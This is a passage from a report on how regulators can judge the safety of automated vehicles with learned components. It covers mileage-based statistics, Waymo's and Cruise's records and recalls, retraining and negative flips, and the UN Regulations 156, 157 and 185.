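That argument depends on evidence of how the network drives without a human supervisor. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", but this record includes the times a driver stepped in. A maker that wanted level 3 approval could reconstruct each of those scenes in a closed-loop simulator and let the network continue without the driver. The share of simulations that ended in a collision would be much more useful to an authority than the distance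 driven, provided the maker had also shown that the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

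## What driverless fleets show about evidence from the road

Unlike the Teslas approved in the Netherlands, driverless taxis in American cities have no driver to correct the network's mistakes. Waymo had run its driverless taxis for 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Nobody can write a complete specification for the neural networks in such a car, but if the cars have driven far enough without hurting people, a regulator might accept that record in place of a specification. The distance needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

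### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*). A regulator who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below *F* must make the test long enough that a car with rate *F* would pass by luck with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal gives

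*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of deaths is below one per 100 million miles, driverless cars have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. Sixteen hours of road testing can suffice under Regulation 157. At 80 km/h, that covers less than 1/370,000 of the distance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They used the American rates for 2013 to calculate how far cars must drive to meet three goals, each at 95% confidence.

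| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of success if it is | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

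Even driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a fleet of 100 cars, as many as Honda planned to lease, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed for a limit of one death per 100 million miles rises from 300 million to about 474 million miles.

The calculation requires no knowledge of the software, which makes it attractive for a learned component. But it assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, and its result is an average over all the conditions the car encounters. It also requires more driving on safer roads. If human drivers kill half as many people per mile on a motorway as on other roads, an automated car must drive twice as far there to show that it is no worse.

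Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. They recommend pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

### Using evidence from before the road test

An assessor normally has some evidence about a car before it goes on the road, such as simulations or a proof that its emergency braking program is correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include this evidence. This is the worst-case method that can also estimate a neural network's total error rate. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and when the data contain very few failures, the answer depends heavily on those guesses.

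The conservative version needs only a rate *ε* that the engineers aimed for and the assessor's confidence *θ* that they achieved it, and assumes the worst about everything else. If no deaths occur, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt on a rate just above the limit *p* that the maker has to meet, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving. The distance needed is then

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *C*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

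In the main example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At roughly 50% confidence, the two methods give the same figure, and at 95% the formula gives zero because the assessor already has the required confidence.

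The result therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from relatively simple safety systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A conventional checker that can overrule an end-to-end network might provide such evidence. A maker whose car relies on a single camera network has much less evidence to offer, so an authority would have little reason to grant it the shorter distance.

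A single death also quickly erases the reduction in required miles. By the same theorem, it raises the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion. After a death, the worst case is that the 90% belief concerned an almost perfect car. Even one death would be extraordinary for such a car, so it counts heavily against that belief. The 1.6 billion figure depends on their assumption that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

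The method still assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Conditions can change even when a car stays in one city, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a change of season as a reason to discount earlier driving. When the software changes, it is also unclear whether miles driven with the old version count for the new one.

### Waymo's record

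Waymo publishes its crash rates in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. The figures to June 2026 include every qualifying crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
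| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars on a graph. The intervals in the table are calculated from its crash counts, assuming the human crash rates are exactly right. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

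The human rates come from police reports and estimates of distance driven. Waymo's analysts exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a company's cars with the one-in-200 figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

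People do not report every crash to the police, so the analysts raise human drivers' injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, and underreporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's employees do most of this work, although they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then judged which remaining crashes a person would normally report to the police. On that basis,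 Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injuries and a longer period. An authority should therefore ask for data on several outcomes in each city.

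Both studies use average drivers as the benchmark, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas Regulation 157 compares the system with a careful driver. Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. To match Waymo's injury record, careful drivers would have to crash 82% less often than average, which is demanding but possible for some groups. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's cars also had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

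There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on city streets in these areas. The result is less informative about the motorway systems that Regulation 157 covers, because Waymo's greatest advantage is at intersections, which motorways do not have. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. In front-to-rear crashes, which are typical of motorways, it had 88, compared with an expected 169. These made up nearly half of its injury crashes, and Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

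The comparisons also do not include freeways, where Waymo has had trouble with road works. In June, NHTSA (2026) published a recall report describing cars that failed to recognise a construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo had already restricted its freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on 30 November because some had entered closed freeway lanes, and that a separate recall the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

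Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would only show a rate below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the national rate Kalra and Paddock used. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death still counts in any comparison that ignores fault.

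If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate, its cars would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower at all. They drive millions of miles a week and could reach that distance within a few years, but their software will have changed many times by then. Waymo also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support a lower death rate only to the extent that the reconstructions are realistic, and they leave out any new kind of crash that the software might cause.

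### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

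Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over rather than stay where it was. The woman's legs were still in a camera's view, but the system did not track them. Pulling over has a similar purpose to the minimum risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157, since it normally makes a stopped car less dangerous. It was the wrong response here because the system had not correctly identified what the car had hit.

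The next day Cruise's staff met regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise also hired, reported in January 2024 that the staff had tried to show the full video but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

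California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

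In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the mileage formula, a company would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to rule out rates in that range, so test driving was unlikely to expose the fault in advance. An engineer doing the hazard analysis could have found it much sooner by asking what the car should do if a person might be underneath it.

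### The school bus recall

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own account of how this happened.

The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could now classify the car as being in the bus's way and drive on. The change in one part of the system had made an old and sensible rule in another part dangerous. The report does not specify whether the new prediction method was learned, but retraining a prediction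 network could cause the same problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own monitoring detects |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a repair in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A repaired car passes a school bus in Austin |
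| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair worked |

Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent software changes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

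After the repair, the cars no longer prioritized clearing the way for a bus. The January case had another cause, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. According to this account, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

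Those five drivers give the violation some context, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But a driver's mistake affects one car, while the August release put the same fault into about 3,000. The January case also shows that an authority has to assess the remote assistants together with the software, because Waymo's crash record depends on both.

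According to NHTSA, most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo said its software repair was complete. The agency's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine both the repair and the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

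### What an authority needs from monitoring

None of the school bus incidents in the recall would have changed Waymo's crash rate. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children, much as SMIRK's detector met its average performance target while missing the construction worker. If an authority collects only crash reports, such a fault won't appear in its data until a child is hit.

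NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but it opened the school bus investigation because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's monitoring had found the first case more than three weeks earlier. Companies should therefore also have to report near misses and serious traffic violations. Outside observers are a useful check on those reports. Austin's school buses, for example, carry cameras that film passing cars, and the NTSB used such video to reconstruct the January case.

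A count of incidents means little without a measure of how often one could have occurred. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, another driverless taxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either because companies do not have to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash for all reporting companies without mileage data, but this cannot establish whether any of them crashes more often than human drivers. For incidents involving school buses, the authority needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met rather than how many miles they drove.

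Event records must distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor does not know how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even calculations meant to be cautious can then give dangerously optimistic results.

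Interventions are also hard to evaluate because they change what happens next. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, engineers still have to reconstruct whether there would have been a crash without braking. For this they need sensor data from before the intervention, which Regulation 157's recorder does not have to keep.

After the Cruise crash, regulators depended on the company for the video. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and the company reported it to NHTSA the same day. NHTSA (2026) records minor injuries and notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The scene resembles Koopman's example of a place where a careful driver slows down in advance. To judge whether the Waymo should have slowed down, an investigator needs its speed and camera images from the seconds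 before the child appeared. The authority should be able to obtain these directly instead of relying on what the company selects.

California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars because they needed a state permit. In Austin, the school district could only ask the operator to restrict its cars. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but it has issued no approval that it could withdraw. The power to suspend or restrict is especially useful for a learned component because finding the cause of a fault may take weeks, while a restriction, such as keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours, can take effect the same day.

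### Evidence gathered without type approval

Waymo and Cruise operated under the American system of self-certification. California issues permits, but bases them largely on the company's own certification. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether a new software version is safe enough, and later checks that process against its crash record. Its good results are evidence that a careful developer can judge the safety of its own software well, but they cannot show whether an outside auditor, working from the documents that Annex 4 requires, would have been able to distinguish Waymo's safety case from Cruise's.

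Waymo also owns every car in its fleet, so it could repair all the affected vehicles within two weeks and can collect sensor data from each of them. A manufacturer that sells cars has to deal with privacy law and with owners who delay updates. Regulation 157 and the new Regulation 185 both require manufacturers to report incidents, but this duty does not give them the data that a taxi operator has.

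The timing also differs, because a European authority has to decide before the first sale, when there are few or no driverless miles to examine. It could approve a restricted version first, in line with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that operators relax restrictions as confidence grows. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 cars and the system drives each one 4,000 miles a year. If nobody is injured, the fleet would cover the 3.9 million injury-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's table in about a year. The 275 million miles without a death would take 69 years, longer than any of the cars or their software would remain in use.

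## When a retrained network needs a new approval

A car's software may change many times before the fleet has driven far enough to provide much evidence about rare crashes. Suppose the maker of an approved level 3 car discovers that its detector often misses grey trucks when the sun is low. Its engineers add 5,000 images of such trucks to the training data and retrain the network. The network's layout, the cameras and the operational design domain (ODD) stay the same, and in tests the new version finds most of the grey trucks. The maker must work out whether it needs the authority's agreement before sending the new version to customers.

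### Regulation 156 and the software number

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, and Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to hold an approval under it. Zastrow (2021) explained on behalf of OICA, in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, that the regulation aims to keep a vehicle's software in line with its type approval. A retrained network falls within its scope because both regulations define software as data as well as instructions.

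The authority first assesses the maker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. This is an audit of processes, and the British authority also interviews the people involved, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. For every update, the maker must then assess whether it affects an approved system. Under United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156*, the maker has to consider three things:

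- whether entries in the information package need to change
- whether the earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its type approval

For the truck detector, the answers to the first and third questions are probably no. The package describes the same cameras, block diagram and ODD as before, and the car has no new function. The answer to the second depends on what "cover" means. On a strict reading, the old network's results cover only that network, so every retraining would go to the authority. A looser reading lets them still apply as long as the maker has no reason to expect worse behaviour. The regulation does not specify which reading applies, and the maker decides first. It must record its reasoning, whether it sought approval, and that the update passed its tests.

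Under Regulation 157, the maker must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type, and the authority then decides whether it requires a revision, an extension or a new approval. A revision only updates the paperwork, and is for changes that the authority considers "unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects". A change that requires further inspections or tests is treated as an extension. A retrained perception network should normally need an extension, because nobody can judge that adverse effects are unlikely without testing the network.

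The software identification number, R157SWIN, links the software in a car to its approval. In Zastrow's steering example, new software changes the number from 0023 to 0024, the authority extends the approval, and the maker tells the authorities that cars already on the road may receive version 0024. An inspector can later read the number to check that the car's software is authorised.

The manufacturer has to change the software identification number only if an update leads to an extension or a new approval. If it decides that a retrained detector needs neither, the old and new networks will have the same number. Regulation 157 also lists the number on the approval form, and a change to the form requires an extension. The two rules are therefore circular, and neither determines when retraining is significant. An authority can still tell the networks apart by asking for the manufacturer's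 register of software versions, which must include checksums or similar data for each number.

Regulators are still revising the rules on software identification numbers. In November 2025 the World Forum adopted a new version of Regulation 156, with 42 votes in favour and none against (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). It can be read as requiring a maker to assign a number for every approval it assesses when updating cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates under that regulation (GlobalAutoRegs). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes common provisions on software identification for thirteen regulations, including Regulation 157. These changes should make versions easier to trace, but they do not settle when a retrained network needs an extension.

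### Learning in the car

The maker could also let each car's network keep learning as the car drives. For this, Annex 4 of Regulation 157 requires only that the maker "document the data processing in case of continuous learning algorithms are implemented". It neither allows nor forbids such learning.

Type approval would be hard to reconcile with learning in individual vehicles. The maker certifies that each car matches the approved one, but cars that learned from different drivers would soon contain different networks. In 2021, CLEPA raised such learning as an open regulatory issue in the discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). Russia considered it impossible to verify the performance of any AI system. CLEPA disagreed and pointed to black-box testing and statistical methods.

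Industry and motorists' groups have since taken similar positions. *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023), a presentation by FIA Region I, the European branch of the motorists' federation FIA, says regulators should not allow self-learning functions in operation. FIA Region I would permit a system to adapt to its driver only if the driver can reset what it has learned. OICA, the carmakers' international association, had already agreed with the FIA about online learning in September 2022. It also accepted that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)).

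In the discussion of CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), France welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, suggested considering a general ban on online learning in vehicles. Japan was concerned about what happens after deployment, and Britain later wanted provisions on training data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft resolution of November 2023 recommended that updates should not significantly modify certified functions without recertification.

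According to a more recent UN document, it is settled practice that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and that the maker must validate, verify and assess a retrained version again before deploying it under Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs). This rule is sound, and it excludes the loosest reading of the test on approved characteristics. But it doesn't specify how much of the assessment the maker must repeat or whether the authority takes part.

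### How one repair affects other images

In an ordinary program, an engineer could fix the weakness by adding a rule, such as relying more on radar when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon. The rule runs only when its condition is true, so a reviewer can find most of what it affects. However, the Waymo school bus recall showed that even old rules can interact badly with a new release.

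A neural network has no separate place for grey trucks. Nearly all of its parameters contribute to its answer for nearly every image. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for image *x*, and *L*(*t*) its error on a training image *t* of a grey truck. One small training step of size *η* changes the parameters to reduce *L*(*t*), and it changes the score for every other image by approximately

Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ −*η* ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*L*(*t*)

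The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes that describe how a quantity responds to each parameter. The product is zero only if the two lists are at right angles, for example because the two images depend on entirely different parameters. Otherwise, a step that helps the network find grey trucks against glare also shifts its score for a motorcycle in a tunnel, up or down. Retraining involves a very large number of such steps. Most shifts are too small to change a decision, but an object that the old network only just detected may fall below the threshold.

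If the engineers train a new network from scratch, it will differ from the old one even if the data are identical, because the starting parameters and the order of the training images are usually random.

### New errors behind a better average

Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon named the resulting errors negative flips in 2021. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The number of errors after an update is

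new errors = old errors − corrected errors + negative flips

Suppose the old detector misses 400 of 100,000 vehicles in a test and the new one misses 300. The maker can truthfully report 25% fewer misses whether the new version corrected 100 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 180 and made 80 new ones.

A recent medical update shows the effect in a real product. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared its second version with the first on the same 300 patients. The new version kept the old network and combined it with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It correctly identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and 88.0% of those without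 it, up from 86.6%. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New version right** | 220 | 8 |
| **New version wrong** | 2 | 70 |

The update corrected eight errors and introduced two, one missed case of the disease and one false alarm. Both new errors were among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type of image the product is meant for. The developers conclude that the new version preserved the old one's performance, which is true of the averages. But two new errors in 222 cases would be a high rate for a car, which passes thousands of vehicles in a day. Keeping the old network as part of the new version probably limited the number of new errors, so a full retraining could produce more.

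Developers can reduce negative flips but have not eliminated them. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight in training to the examples that the old model had classified correctly, and found that combining several networks reduced negative flips further. In 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues reported up to 40% fewer negative flips in updates of language models, including one from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

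An auditor should therefore ask for a table like the one above for each object class, such as trucks, motorcycles and pedestrians, and examine each negative flip. For comparison, two retrainings on identical data would show how many flips arise by chance.

### How many of the old miles still count

Assume that cars with the old detector drove 100 million miles without a dangerous failure, and that the new version has since driven one million miles, also without one. The mileage formula gives these limits:

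| Evidence | Dangerous failures are rarer than | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 100 million miles | 1 in 33 million miles | 95% |
| New version, 1 million miles | 1 in 330,000 miles | 95% |
| Both added together | 1 in 34 million miles | 95%, if retraining changed nothing |

The maker cannot use the third row, because it assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the maker has to show. The new miles alone are weak evidence of that. If retraining had raised the failure rate to ten times the old limit, the new version would still have about a 74% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

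Discarding the old miles altogether would be too strict, since the two networks probably behave alike in most situations. A maker could count, say, half of the old miles, but it would have no good reason to choose a half over a tenth. It is better to measure the difference between the versions directly. Every dangerous failure of the new version is either one that the old version would also have had or a negative flip, so

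failure rate (new) ≤ failure rate (old) + rate of dangerous negative flips

The old miles limit the first term. To limit the second, the maker can run the new detector on sensor recordings from earlier drives. If it finds no dangerous negative flip in 10 million recorded miles, such flips are rarer than one in 3.3 million miles, and the sum of the two limits is about one dangerous failure in 3 million miles. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the sum is at least 90%. This combined limit is far weaker than the one from the old record, but about nine times as strong as the one from the million new miles alone.

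The comparison also takes little human work, because people need to examine only the scenes where the two detectors disagree. It misses objects that both detectors overlook, but the old detector's road record already covers the harm from those. The method works only if traffic remains similar and the maker has kept the recordings. Alternatively, the new detector can run in the background in customers' cars without controlling them. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 4,000 miles a year with the system would need two and a half years to cover 10 million miles, whereas Waymo's fleet would need only weeks.

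For a planning or end-to-end network, the maker needs a closed-loop simulator instead of recordings, because the network's decisions change where the car goes.

Tests of the brakes, the computer hardware and a conventional safety checker remain valid after the network is retrained if those parts have not changed. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may need new thresholds if it relies on the network's internal responses. If the maker retrains two redundant networks with the same added truck images, it must remeasure how often they fail together.

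### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without new submissions. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this applies only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

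A plan may cover a retrained or altered model, slight changes to the intended use, and new inputs such as images from another scanner (*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024)). Fibresolve's plan covered its second version, which had to meet the same targets as the original and be no more than 10 percentage points worse in either kind of accuracy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance, praises these plans because they set the limits of acceptable change in advance. However, RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use a plan, a result they called a "missed opportunity". One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to know when it applies what it will want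 to change later.

Repairs to a detector are predictable enough for such a plan. The maker does not know which objects the network will miss, but it can be fairly sure that it will have to add images and retrain. A plan for the car in the example might contain these terms:

- **Permitted change:** retraining with additional images, with the same sensors and network layout and no wider ODD.
- **Tests:** all simulated and track tests again, a comparison on recorded drives, and images that the technical service keeps secret from the maker.
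- **Limits:** a maximum number of negative flips for each type of road user, and none that would have led to a collision.
- **Exit:** if the new version misses any limit, the maker must apply for an ordinary extension.

Keeping the test images secret prevents the maker from tuning successive versions to the test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA guidance likewise asks for sequestered test data. The technical service could also replace some of the images for each update.

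Vehicle regulators should not copy the medical margins. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, a margin of 10 percentage points would let its successor miss almost 12%. But they should keep the comparison with the originally approved version, because if each version only had to be nearly as good as the previous one, small losses could add up to a large one.

The main benefit would be speed. While an authority considers an extension, cars with the old detector keep missing grey trucks. The maker could exclude low sun from the ODD until the repair arrives, but customers would then lose the function in that condition.

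European law already contains a similar exemption. Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a provider needs no new assessment for changes it defined at the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law, so Regulation 157 would have to be amended to add such an exemption. The maker could still notify the authority of every retraining and submit the results, but the authority would already have agreed which results are good enough.

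Such a plan is more sensitive for cars than for American medical devices because countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. If the Dutch authority accepted a German approval that included a plan, it would also be accepting networks that do not exist yet. It would therefore need to see the plan's tests and limits before the German authority approved them, and the results of each update afterwards.

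## The UN regulation on automated driving systems adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which covers city streets and driverless taxis as well as motorways. It is much broader than Regulation 157, and approval will depend less on tests with fixed limits and more on the maker's safety case, processes and reports on how the system performs on the road.

### One set of requirements for two legal systems

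The forum adopted two parallel texts. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains corresponding requirements under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that this second text is a non-binding harmonised standard. Each country decides whether and how to adopt it, and can combine it with self-certification.

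Regulation 185 applies to cars, trucks, buses and certain light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It covers automation levels 3 to 5, and the system must perform the entire driving task within its operational design domain (ODD). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that this task does not include choosing the destination or planning the route.

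Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to respond. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote. A country can also accept the regulation but postpone applying it.

Regulation 157 will continue alongside the new Regulation 185. A Council of the EU document on the June vote lists it among the many regulations that the forum might amend, and further amendments are pending. Both regulations cover level 3 motorway systems such as Drive Pilot. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will require approval under Regulation 185 for any vehicle at level 3 or above. If the EU does, makers of new motorway systems will have little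 reason to seek approval under Regulation 157 alone.

### Fewer fixed tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new texts rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The table compares the two regulations.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Motorways and similar roads | Any road in the declared ODD |
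| Safety argument | Spread over several documents | One documented safety case |
| Human benchmark | Careful driver, with a formula and two driver models for some conflicts | Competent and careful driver, without numerical limits |
| Physical tests | Minimum set on track and road | Maker's own tests, which the authority can supplement |
| Incident reports | No deadline | Prompt notice, 30-day follow-up, annual data |

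Regulation 185's wide scope makes fixed tests hard to write. Regulation 157 can prescribe a cut-in test because every system it covers drives on similar roads. With fixed tests, Regulation 185 would need separate ones for a city bus, a taxi and a truck that travels only between two depots. *Shaping the standard* (2026), a statement by the suppliers' association CLEPA, whose experts helped to draft the regulation, stresses that the rules favour no particular technology or driving function. A test written for a car with separate perception and planning might be meaningless for an end-to-end network.

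Authorities may still demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests to check a maker's claims, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global text. This helps with learned components because the authority can look for the weakest part of the safety case and test it, and the maker cannot train its network for a known list of tests. But the result depends heavily on the authority's skill, whereas under Regulation 157 even an inexperienced authority will check that the car stops for a pedestrian dummy.

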